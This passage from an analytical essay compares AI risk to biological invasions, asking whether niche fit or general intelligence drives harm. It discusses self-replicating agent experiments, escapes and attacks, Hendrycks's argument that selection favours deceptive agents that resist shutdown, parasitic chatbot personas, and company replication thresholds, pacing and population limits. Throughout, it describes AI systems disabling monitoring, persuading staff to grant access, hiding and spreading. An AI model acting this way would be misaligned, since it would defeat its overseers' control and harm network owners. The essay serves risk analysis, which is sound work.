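Organisms can also alter an environment to suit themselves, which biologists call niche construction. Pinker mentions beavers, which created ponds and then evolved traits for living in them. *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction* describes how humans turned wild habitats into farmland and later into cities. Niche construction does not require intelligence, since Devonian plants altered the planet's atmosphere. But a species without intelligence tends to make the same kind of change everywhere, while humans irrigate deserts and drain marshes. A capable AI system might also adapt its changes to each environment, disabling the monitoring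 on one network and persuading an employee to give it access to another.

The equation of Hui and colleagues can express this advantage with a small change. There, f is the growth rate of a rare newcomer with fixed traits, x, in a physical environment, E, with residents, S. A generally intelligent system can instead choose its method after it has studied the place. If X is the set of methods it can think of and carry out, and c is the extra cost of being so capable, its growth rate is

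$$f_{\text{general}}(E,S)=\max_{x\in X} f(x\mid E,S)-c$$

A system grows at the rate its best available method allows, minus its cost. The cost matters because a more capable model usually needs more expensive hardware. The table compares a simple program with only one method to a capable system whose extra cost is 0.2.

| Network | Growth rate of the simple program | Best method open to the able system | Growth rate of the able system |
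|---|---|---|---|
| Has the flaw the program uses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Has a different flaw | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Has no flaw the able system can find | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

The simple program does better on the first network because it has the right method and costs less to run. Only the able system can grow on the second, and neither can grow on the third. Greater intelligence would add methods to X, so some networks of the third kind, though perhaps not all, would become networks of the second kind. *General intelligence* notes that humans can work out how to send probes to other planets but cannot reverse a strong cryptographic hash, a one-way scrambling of data.

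General intelligence produces the niche fit, much as a locksmith's skill produces a key that opens one particular door. The two explanations are therefore distinct, though they may seem the same. In the second network, the able system's population still grows because its method matches that network. A simple program that copied the method would match the network equally well with fewer resources.

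Niche fit and general intelligence remain distinct explanations of harm, because a system's fit can come from sources other than its own intelligence. Kudzu's traits evolved, and gardeners gave it the opportunity to spread. The people who found the flaw and wrote the Slammer worm used their general intelligence to fit it to its niche. OpenAI's experimental model had practised in surroundings like the ones it later exploited. The two views differ on how much of the harm from autonomous systems will come from fit that the systems work out for themselves, and how much from fit that comes from people, training or luck.

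The argument also depends on how intelligence is defined. If general intelligence means the ability to reach goals across many environments, then a highly intelligent system will succeed in many environments almost by definition. Carlsmith avoids this by using "intelligence" for a group of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and explicitly not for success in achieving objectives. Whether those abilities bring power over the world is then a factual question, and Franklin's crew starved despite having all of them.

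### Keeping up with defenders

A system that relies on one opening is in trouble once people close it, while a system that can find others may carry on. Suppose that an attacker finds a new flaw every a days on average, at random times, and that defenders take an average of d days to fix each one. In the long run, the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw on any given day is

$$P=1-e^{-d/a}$$

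An attacker that finds a new flaw every 30 days on average, with each flaw lasting 60 days, has a way in about 86% of the time. A worm that relies on a single flaw loses its way in permanently once someone fixes that flaw. If defenders fix each flaw in six days instead of 60, the attacker that keeps finding flaws has a way in only 18% of the time. It would have to find a new flaw every three days to get back to 86%.

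Only the ratio of d to a matters, so an attacker gains nothing from becoming twice as fast if the defenders do too. The comparison with mammoths is weak on this point. According to Pinker, humans had an advantage over their prey because they could invent new attacks in real time, while the prey could adapt only by evolving. People defending a computer network can also think in real time, and they can use AI to find flaws before an attacker does.

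One reason Carlsmith gives for expecting AI systems to be faster is that computer chips can run about ten million times as fast as neurons fire. But the speed that matters is how long a system takes to solve a whole problem, which varies greatly from one problem to another. A fast chip isn't enough to make a system quick at this. An old laptop's chip is also far faster than a neuron, yet people don't worry that the laptop will outwit them.

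Carlsmith also stresses the difference between harm that spreads passively and harm from something that is trying to spread. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not resist. A system that seeks power might hide, copy itself or mislead the people looking for it. He thinks many systems could have a reason to seek power whatever their final goals, because power is useful for achieving almost anything. Agency therefore matters as well as intelligence, since a brilliant system that only answered questions and had no aims of its own would not resist people's efforts to stop it.

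He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to contain a system before it did catastrophic damage if that system did not seek power. The chestnut fungus is a reason for caution about this view, because people noticed it early and tried to stop it but failed. Pathogens also keep adapting to human defences without any thought, as when bacteria become resistant to a drug.

Bacteria adapt best when they face one obstacle at a time. Suppose a patient carries a billion bacteria, and one in a hundred million has a chance mutation that protects it from a drug. About ten bacteria will survive treatment and multiply. If doctors give two such drugs together, and each requires a different mutation, the chance that even one bacterium can survive both is about one in ten million. This is an important reason doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. If they gave one drug after the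 other, the survivors of the first could multiply until one also had the second mutation.

Natural selection can get a species past a series of obstacles if passing each one brings more offspring. It cannot favor a trait because the trait will help with an obstacle the species has not met yet, or because a loss now will lead to a gain later. A planner can prepare for future obstacles and accept early losses. For example, a burglar might take a job as a cleaner months before a robbery, which brings no stolen goods at the time but removes several obstacles later.

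### Getting past many barriers

Seriously harming a whole civilisation might require succeeding at many different tasks, such as breaking into networks, staying hidden, obtaining money, persuading people and operating machinery. A specialist might succeed at one of these tasks 90% of the time and at each of the others 10% of the time, while a generalist might succeed at each task 60% of the time. If the tasks are independent, the chance of succeeding at all of them is the product of the separate chances.

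| Number of different barriers | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.216 |
| 5 | 0.00009 | 0.078 |

The specialist is more dangerous than the generalist when there is only one barrier and it suits the specialist's skill. With five different barriers, the generalist is more than 800 times as likely to get through. On this view, past incidents may be a poor guide to a catastrophe, because most involved only one or two barriers, which a narrow talent can be enough to overcome.

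The result depends on how bad the specialist is outside its speciality. If it passed each of the other four barriers half the time, its overall chance of success would be 5.6%, not far below the generalist's. The result also depends on the barriers being independent. If one stolen administrator's password opened all five, a specialist in stealing passwords would have a 90% chance of success.

Many attempts can also make up for a low chance of success. If about 900 specialists each tried independently, the chance that at least one got through would be the same as for a single generalist. If an attacker can retry each barrier without starting again, ten tries at each would raise the specialist's chance from 0.00009 to about 0.18, and the generalist's to more than 0.99. In practice the specialist might gain less, because a system with few methods is likely to repeat the attempt that has just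 failed.

Specialists can also combine. Five of them, each with a 90% chance of passing a different barrier, would have a 59% chance of passing all five, over seven times the generalist's chance. But they would have to hand over to one another four times, and if each handover worked only 60% of the time, the team's chance would fall to 7.7%, about the same as the generalist's. People could coordinate such a team, as criminal groups already do with separate tools for breaking in and for stealing money. Carlsmith would count a team of AI specialists as one advanced system if together they could do the work, so his argument does not depend on a single generalist.

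Some very large harms do not involve many kinds of barrier. The plague bacterium killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, mainly by getting past the same biological defences in one person after another. The argument from many barriers is stronger for human extinction or a permanent loss of control, which would require overcoming survivors in very different places who would try very different ways of stopping the threat.

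Richards and colleagues find the barriers reassuring. AI systems depend on people to mine metals, run power stations, make chips and build data centres. A superintelligence that killed everyone before machines could do all this would destroy its own means of support. They describe each major step towards full automation as a checkpoint where people could intervene. Those who fear superintelligence can agree that the checkpoints exist but expect a sufficiently capable system to get past them, perhaps by persuading people that it is safe.

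A third possibility is that people remove the barriers themselves. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. Karnofsky uses an older forecast to estimate that the computing power needed to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies for a year. General ability matters in this scenario, but so does the number of systems. He expects that people will mostly spread these systems through the economy themselves, and perhaps give them control of robots and weapons, because it would be profitable. The more control people hand over, the fewer barriers remain and the less intelligence a system needs to get past them.

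## Do findings about species carry over to AI?

Much of the case for niche fit comes from plants and animals, so it bears on AI only if what holds for beetles and snakes also holds for software. The argument for carrying the findings over can be put in three lines:

1. An invader's success depends largely on its fit with the new place, the number of arrivals and how open the place is.
2. Autonomous systems spread by similar processes.
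3. Therefore the harm they do will depend largely on the same things.

The argument draws a conclusion about harm from premises about spread. Ricciardi and Cohen found almost no link between how fast species spread and how badly they affect native ones. So the argument shows, at most, what the spread of autonomous systems will depend on, and the damage each copy does needs a separate explanation.

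The claim that the processes are similar can also mean several things. It may mean only that more arrivals make at least one success more likely, whether they are beetles or programs. It may mean that both form populations that grow when gains exceed losses, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model of AI agents. Neither claim requires anything to evolve. A bolder claim is that AI systems also adapt as species do, because the variants that leave the most copies become more common. Most of the published debate is about this claim.

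### Hendrycks's evolutionary account

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) contrasts two pictures of a dangerous AI. In the older picture, a single "idiot savant" pursues one goal to the extreme, such as making paper clips, and escapes from a laboratory to destroy humanity. In Hendrycks's picture, many AI agents compete with one another, and the dangerous ones resemble an invasive species that gradually displaces people. In that world, an agent obsessed with paper clips would lose to rivals without the obsession.

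Hendrycks imagines that some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught. Agents with the weaker rule have more options, so they generally get better results and more companies copy them. After many rounds, agents that deceive people or make themselves hard to switch off could become common even if nobody wanted those traits. Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning only that they spread their own information at the expense of others. The lancet liver fluke is selfish in this sense, though it intends nothing. It makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal, the fluke's next host, is likely to eat them both.

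Hendrycks's account draws on both niche fit and intelligence. The agents spread because they suit a competitive market, and this selection would lead them to act against people. Hendrycks also expects AI to surpass people in every cognitive field, and thinks this lead is what would make selfish agents so hard to control. *Robot Evolution*, a paper on the ethics of robots that evolve, puts less weight on intelligence. It argues that robots as clever as animals could do significant harm because of their physical features, especially if many of them cooperated as ants and wasps do.

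### The conditions for natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble the earlier ones they derive from, and some variants must leave more copies than others. None of these conditions requires genes. For a trait to be selected for, it must also help cause the difference in the number of copies. If a chatbot sells well only because its maker has a large sales team, its sense of humour will spread too, but the humour has not been selected for.

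Hendrycks bases his account on the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one round of copying to the next:

$$\Delta \bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here z is how much of the trait an agent has, w is the number of copies it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term, based on the covariance of w and z, is the effect of selection. It is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term is the average change in the trait between an agent and its copies, and is zero if the copies are exact.

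Suppose half the agents in a market cut corners, and each of them leaves 1.2 copies per round while each careful agent leaves one. Selection alone would raise the share of corner-cutters from 50% to about 54.5% in one round and to 86% in ten. If developers also retrained a tenth of the corner-cutting copies to be careful in each round, the second term would subtract about 5.5 percentage points in the first round, slightly more than selection adds. The table shows where the share would settle.

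| Corner-cutting copies retrained each round | Eventual share of agents that cut corners |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 5% | 70% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 15% | 10% |
| 20% | None |

Today's AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions in a broad sense. They vary; in Gray Swan's tests, some models cheated in under 1% of runs and others in more than half. Developers reuse the code, data and often the parameters of earlier models, and customers adopt some models far more than others. However, Hendrycks lists ten kinds of thing that meet the conditions, including languages, musical genres and car designs, so meeting them is weak evidence of danger. The danger depends on which traits lead to more copies, and how strongly.

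*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists selection pressures among seven risk factors for groups of interacting agents. It traces these pressures to training and to the choices of people who deploy and use the agents. Those people may want different things, as when a developer retrains a flattering model that its users would rather keep. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, argues that companies, regulators and consumers together currently favour obedient and helpful systems. Gray Swan's results give this some support, because newer models mostly cheated less than older ones from the same developer.

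Developers can only remove what they detect, though. In the example, they might retrain 20% of the agents that cut corners openly but only 5% of those that hide it. The first group would die out, and the second would grow to 70% of the population.

Each self-copying agent in Palisade's experiments copied a model's parameters exactly, so the model had no inherited variation for natural selection to act on. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites these experiments as a warning but acknowledges that such copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Few of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face reproduced, but something like selection acted on the techniques they shared on their message board. Those techniques varied, outlasted the agents that posted them and spread when they worked.

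### Domesticated and feral AI

The most disputed difference between AI and species is that people design AI systems and copy them on purpose. Boudry and Friederich compare AI to livestock and crops, whose breeders select for traits people want, such as docility. In an earlier paper, *Evolvable AI*, Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control.

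Programs can evolve under ecosystem conditions. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes Tierra, a sealed-off digital world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, and so did parasites of the parasites. It is less clear how close current AI development comes to this. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to write modified versions and tests the results. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that the process is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that determine which agents have descendants.

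However, breeding may not keep AI under control. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* points out that farmers bred animals and plants for traits that did not affect human control over them, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may make it harder to control. Boudry answers that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. But chess programs have almost no general intelligence, so they are poor evidence about whether people can control systems that can write code and persuade people.

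Control is also spread among many people. Anyone can modify an open-weight model, and some users want one that evades filters or breaks into networks. Boudry compares this to medieval crop breeding, which thousands of farmers did without a central plan. He says the resulting harm would still come from human intentions. Hendrycks thinks this distinction means little when competition dictates what people choose, as when a company must adopt ruthless agents to survive. On both accounts, the systems that spread are those that suit the people who copy them, which is a form of niche fit. Boudry and Hendrycks disagree about whether people could change the outcome by choosing differently.

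Some domesticated animals and plants also return to the wild, even though domestication can make them worse at living there, according to the review *Getting Back to Nature*. Feral pigs, one of Pearson's examples of a destructive invader, descend from farm animals. A reader of Boudry's essay notes that feral dogs still tend to be friendlier to people than wolves are, and an escaped AI model might likewise keep much of its training. But feral pigs ruin fields by digging for food, which requires no hostility to people.

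### Other differences between AI and species

Developers can retrain a model in weeks, while island birds may need many generations to adapt to a new predator. Niche fit is therefore a weaker guide to long-term risk for AI than for species, because the weaknesses a newcomer exploits can disappear much faster. But the newcomer can change just as quickly, and a new version may be able to enter networks that the old one could not.

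Autonomous systems need chips, electricity and someone to pay for them, which people can withdraw, unlike the sunlight that kudzu needs. For now, this dependence supports the niche-fit view because it ties each system to the places that can run it. Air and colleagues thought that finding suitable servers would be the main obstacle for self-copying agents. The same dependence could also bring AI into competition with people. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports the warning in *Evolvable AI* that an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later divert energy and computing power that people need. To do that, the system would have to gain resources faster than people could cut them off.

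Unlike Guam's birds, people who defend computer networks can study a newcomer and use AI against it. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has continued for decades without a catastrophe. Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect defence favours the systems best at evading it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. When both sides can think, the result depends on which is more capable as well as on how many openings there were at the start. General intelligence is therefore more important in AI than in most invasions.

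Boudry is also reassured that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. This is broadly true of parasites and hosts with a long shared history, but the relevant comparison for a feral AI is a newcomer, such as the chytrid fungus or the brown tree snake.

The main reason to expect intelligence to matter more for AI than for animals is that an AI agent can pursue a goal that requires it to spread, whereas rats as a species have no plan to colonise an island. An AI agent could also read the emails of people trying to stop it, which no introduced species in the invasion databases could do.

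Those databases cover thousands of introductions, and researchers still argue about what they show. For AI, there are a few sets of experiments and some well-documented incidents, but no comparable record of failed attempts. The categories are also loose. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings until it has measurable thresholds. The lack of data weakens numerical claims on both sides, including any estimate of how much general intelligence adds to harm.

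### Chatbot personas that users passed on

In 2025, people spread certain chatbot characters to one another without anyone breaking into a computer. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes a surge in these characters, which Lopez calls personas, that began around the start of April, mostly among users of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Users announced that their chatbot had "awakened". The personas wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own awareness, and many users came to see theirs as a friend or romantic partner.

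Some users posted "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others made "spores", files that describe a particular persona in enough detail for it to continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on the later GPT-5, and about half worked. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August, users campaigned for its return, and the company restored it within days.

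The personas spread because people were attached to them, and their skill at solving problems mattered little. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4o, but members of these communities complained that it was less likely to produce such personas. GPT-4o's manner suited a particular group of users. Lopez thought the strongest predictors of who would be affected were an interest in mysticism, heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, and mental illness. This looks like niche fit, although a much cruder program could not have held the conversations.

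The evidence is thin. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, but gives no estimate of how common the personas were. Lopez had no comparison group of similar users without a persona, and the search would have missed people who kept theirs private. The list of predictors is therefore an impression, as is Lopez's judgement that most of the personas harmed their users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs.

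It is also unclear how much the personas spread from person to person. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases. One reason Lopez gives is that users were upset to find other people posting what they had taken for their own discoveries. If the themes did arise independently, much of the surge may have come from GPT-4o repeatedly producing the same kind of character after an update in late March. In Hui and colleagues' equation, that would be a high arrival rate, γ, and the population might not have been able to sustain itself. Lopez attributes the decline in August to the retirement of GPT-4o, which fits this explanation, but new cases continued to appear.

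A commenter objected to the comparison with parasites because a parasite's host does not usually volunteer, whereas someone who believes that a chatbot is a person in distress may pass on its messages out of misguided altruism. Lopez replied that the host's motives don't settle the matter, because an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus would still have a parasite even if it felt happy. The commenter also made the point, which is harder to answer, that nobody can predict which text will spread next without knowing why people share these texts and ignore so many others.

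*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, tries to make the comparison testable. It treats the pattern of text as the parasite and the persona as a symptom, so a persona could be sincerely kind while the pattern spread in harmful ways. Patterns that rely on a long private relationship should become fairly mild, since they survive only if the user stays well enough to continue. Patterns that spread through posts or the training data of later models can harm the user more and still survive. The essay predicts that different routes of spread will produce distinct strains, and that personas still looking uniform in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection. Checking this would require a systematic count of cases, which neither essay provides.

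### Mutualism

When two species meet, one may displace the other, or both may benefit, which is called mutualism. Hendrycks gives the example of reef corals, which shelter algae and supply them with compounds they need. The algae give the corals up to 90% of the organic material they make. Many relationships between people and AI agents are already mutualistic, because the agents do useful work and people pay to keep them running. *Persona Parasitology* suggests that even chatbot personas might evolve toward mutualism if the ones that are good for their users last longer and spread further.

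*Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, reports a proposal by Rainey and Hochberg that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", much as two microbes once merged to form complex cells. This is speculative, and it would require more than close cooperation. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes changes in how information is stored and passed on from the emergence of a new unit of selection. To become such a unit, humans and AI would have to survive and reproduce together.

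Hendrycks doubts that a mutualism with advanced AI would last, because people may have little to offer systems that do everything better. Agents that stopped spending resources on people would then have an advantage over those that continued. Designers could make the systems depend on human wellbeing, but he expects the systems to evolve ways around this eventually. People do have something to offer now, since they control the chips, power and money. But the arrangement could change when conditions do, as it can with gut bacteria. These bacteria help people digest food, but when antibiotics kill some of them, others can multiply out of control and make their host ill.

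A mutualism can also help an invader harm others. Pines planted in the Southern Hemisphere often failed until foresters brought in the fungi that live on their roots, and several pine species then became serious invaders. A company that profits from a reckless AI agent could similarly help it by giving it servers and customers, while other people suffer the damage.

### Which findings transfer

The findings that carry over best depend least on biology.

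| Finding about species | How well it transfers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts make success more likely | Well | This is arithmetic, as long as the attempts are not all alike |
| Success depends on the match between newcomer and place | Well | Hardware, software flaws and permissions limit where a system can run |
| Wide spread and great harm are different things | Well | One agent with powerful access can do great damage without spreading |
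| Residents and enemies hold newcomers back | Partly | Human defenders can study an attack and repair their systems on purpose |
| Small groups can fail where large ones succeed | Partly | AI agents could have a critical group size, but nobody has measured one |
| Unprepared victims suffer most | Partly | People can learn of an attack elsewhere before it reaches them |
| Larger-brained birds and mammals establish a little more often | Not at all | The differences in ability are small, and none of the animals could plan an invasion |
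| Particular rates, such as one pest per ten established species | Not at all | They come from particular groups of species and vary widely even there |

The brain-size studies address intelligence most directly, but their findings carry over to AI least well. They compare birds with birds and mammals with mammals, so the modest advantage they found for larger brains doesn't establish that intelligence will matter only modestly for AI. The finding that a newcomer can spread without intelligence doesn't depend on an analogy with living things, because the Slammer computer worm spread without it.

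## What the answer changes in threat models and safeguards

A threat model sets out how a harm would come about, including who or what acts, the steps involved and the defences in the way. If the harm is an AI agent copying itself from server to server, someone who thinks general intelligence matters most will start with how capable the agent is, because a sufficiently capable one could get past defences that looked adequate. Someone who thinks niche fit matters most will start with which servers could run the agent, how many of them have flaws it can exploit and how many copies people are likely to launch. The two threat models call for different tests and safeguards.

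### Company thresholds for self-replication

AI companies' safety policies mostly start from capability. A company names abilities that could be dangerous, sets a threshold for each, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

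Air and colleagues, who ran Palisade's self-replication tests, report that Anthropic and OpenAI no longer treat autonomous replication as a trigger for safeguards. The companies' documents largely support this.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three "tracked categories" that can hold up a release: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Replication used to fall under a broader category, model autonomy. OpenAI moved it to a second list, "research categories", which the company studies but does not use as release thresholds, because, it says, its threat models for replication are "not yet sufficiently mature". To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions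 of dollars in damage.

A model that replicates by hacking could still trigger safeguards under the cybersecurity category, but only if it could automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or automate the discovery and use of important flaws. A model that could spread only through neglected servers, like the one Palisade used, might stay below the threshold and still find plenty of hosts.

Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models with some of the skills needed for replication. By version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the only thresholds concerned weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research. The policy also had a "checkpoint", which a model reached when it could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic mentioned replication there as an example of another ability that might deserve attention.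 Air and colleagues therefore simplify slightly when they write that replication became the checkpoint. They add that version 3.0, from February 2026, leaves replication out of the thresholds.

Anthropic has given little explanation for how its policy treats replication. In the 2025 policy, the company wrote that it had consulted experts and forecasters and that its thresholds reflected its understanding of "the most pressing catastrophic risks". The change notes published with the policy, which run to May 2026, do not mention replication (Anthropic, 2026). A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected to the change from trigger to checkpoint, partly because Anthropic had not explained it.

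Dropping the self-replication threshold is easier to defend if general intelligence drives harm. A model that can automate AI research or break into well-defended systems can probably copy itself too, so tests for those harder skills would also catch models that can self-replicate. On the niche-fit view, a model could be good at copying itself and mediocre at everything else, so those tests could miss it. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 in Palisade's tests while needing only one processor.

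If a model has not reached a high-risk threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no further safety measures for compressed versions of it unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. But a compressed model can run on many more computers, so its niche may grow even as its test scores fall slightly.

Restoring the threshold would not solve this problem by itself. Companies apply these policies to their own models, and the small models most likely to suit neglected servers may come from a developer with no such policy.

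### Slowing the frontier

If harm rises with general capability, the most direct remedy is to slow the growth of that capability. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. He also cites the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he worries that within six to 12 months a similar, more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

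Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time could not act as agents and researchers could learn little from them about controlling dangerous ones. Current models can act as agents and are more useful for this research, so he believes even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation, including speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development completely. He still considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable.

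His botnet scenario depends mainly on capability, but it also requires many agents and an internet full of computers they can hijack. Someone who favours niche fit as the explanation could therefore support a slowdown too, to allow time to repair those computers.

A speed limit requires something to measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Companies would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If the model gives a probability pₜ to the piece of text that actually comes next at position t, its loss over T positions is

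$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t$$

Better predictions give a lower loss. Researchers often convert the loss to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the proposal but finds three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. 凤凰网科技's Chinese news article *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a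 loss limit would have stopped the less capable model first.

Companies could also make the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any real text containing that letter, so its loss would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

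Kaplan still objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unwanted behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If so, two models with the same general score could pose very different risks because they were trained in different environments. Kaplan would also track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

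Limits on computing power have a similar problem. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, quotes an Anthropic co-founder as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models were among the most capable available when they were released, and a rule that applied only above that level could miss them. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead limit the total computing power a company uses to improve capabilities. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, so that companies would gain less by relabelling such work as something else.

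Any of these limits could let unused discoveries accumulate. Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit, but warn that capability could jump if a company broke the limit or someone stole its methods.

Limits on frontier models also do not restrict weaker systems. They would not have affected the Slammer worm, and they do not remove open-weight models that people have already downloaded. During a slowdown, people could keep building software that adapts those models to particular jobs, including criminal ones. Defenders would have the same extra time, so the effect on risk would depend on whether attackers or defenders used it better.

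### Limiting how many agents work together

Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing" in addition to slower capability growth. A laboratory would gradually increase the number of agents in a controlled setting and check at each size whether the population could sustain itself. They call these checks ecological red teaming. Unlike ordinary red teaming, which looks for failures in one agent or a fixed group, the checks test whether a population can add members.

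The laboratory would measure how the group's success rate changes with its size, how many agents each success could add, and how quickly defenders remove agents. It would use these measurements to estimate the critical population and keep its deployments below that size. It would have to repeat the work for each new generation of models, because groups of better agents can start growing at smaller sizes.

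These measurements could require thousands of attempts. In Crawley and Tanaka's main example, going from 16 agents to 32 raises the success rate only from 10% to about 12.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the laboratory would need about 3,300 joint attempts at each size. Comparing 16 agents with 256 would take only about 270 attempts at each size, because the larger group would succeed about 18.3% of the time. But the laboratory would then have to contain 256 agents that were trying to break into computers and multiply, and OpenAI's experience in July shows that containment can fail.

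In this model, the number of agents that can share what they learn matters more than the number running, and it may be far smaller. A company could run 10,000 agents in isolated groups of 16, and each group would stay well under the example's critical population of 463. The groups would have to be unable to find one another the way OpenAI's agents did, so population pacing depends partly on closing the openings in the environment that would let them connect.

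It also depends on someone controlling the population. A company can count the agents on its own servers, but once a model's weights are public, nobody can tell how many copies are running. A criminal group could run 500 copies if it had enough computers. The developer of such a model would have to estimate the critical population before release and assume that someone will exceed it.

### Monitoring and repairing the environment

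If niche fit drives harm, evaluators should test cheap models as well as leading ones. They should test each model with the best software people have built around it, in the kinds of network where people will run it. They would also need to monitor systems after release, because a harmless system can become harmful when its surroundings change. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach further by deriving three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems.

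Epidemiologists have long used a simpler indicator, the basic reproduction number. For self-copying agents it would be

$$R_0=b\,\ell$$

Here b is the number of new copies each copy sets up per day, and ℓ is the average number of days a copy runs before it stops. The population grows while R₀ is above 1. If each copy sets up 0.1 new ones per day and lasts 12 days, R₀ is 1.2. If defenders cut the average life to 8 days, R₀ would fall to 0.8. A better model that set up 0.15 copies per day would bring it back to 1.2.

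R₀ is useful because it puts improvements in the model and in the defences on the same scale, but it doesn't measure impact, which can be large even when R₀ is zero.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the broadest case for working on the environment AI systems operate in. They argue that both the benefits and the risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, and that deployment in high-stakes work is slow. Their main policy for catastrophic risks is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. For example, after automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators added circuit breakers that pause trading when prices fall too fast, whether a sophisticated program or a crude one caused the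 fall.

One of their examples is close to a fixed-system test. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its apparent accuracy depended partly on data about whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which came too late to warn the doctor.

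Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They warn that drastic measures against it would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. This is a serious danger if they are right, but the events of 2026 count against part of their argument. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a developer's internal test, so the harm came before any release to customers. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against a system that escapes from a laboratory.

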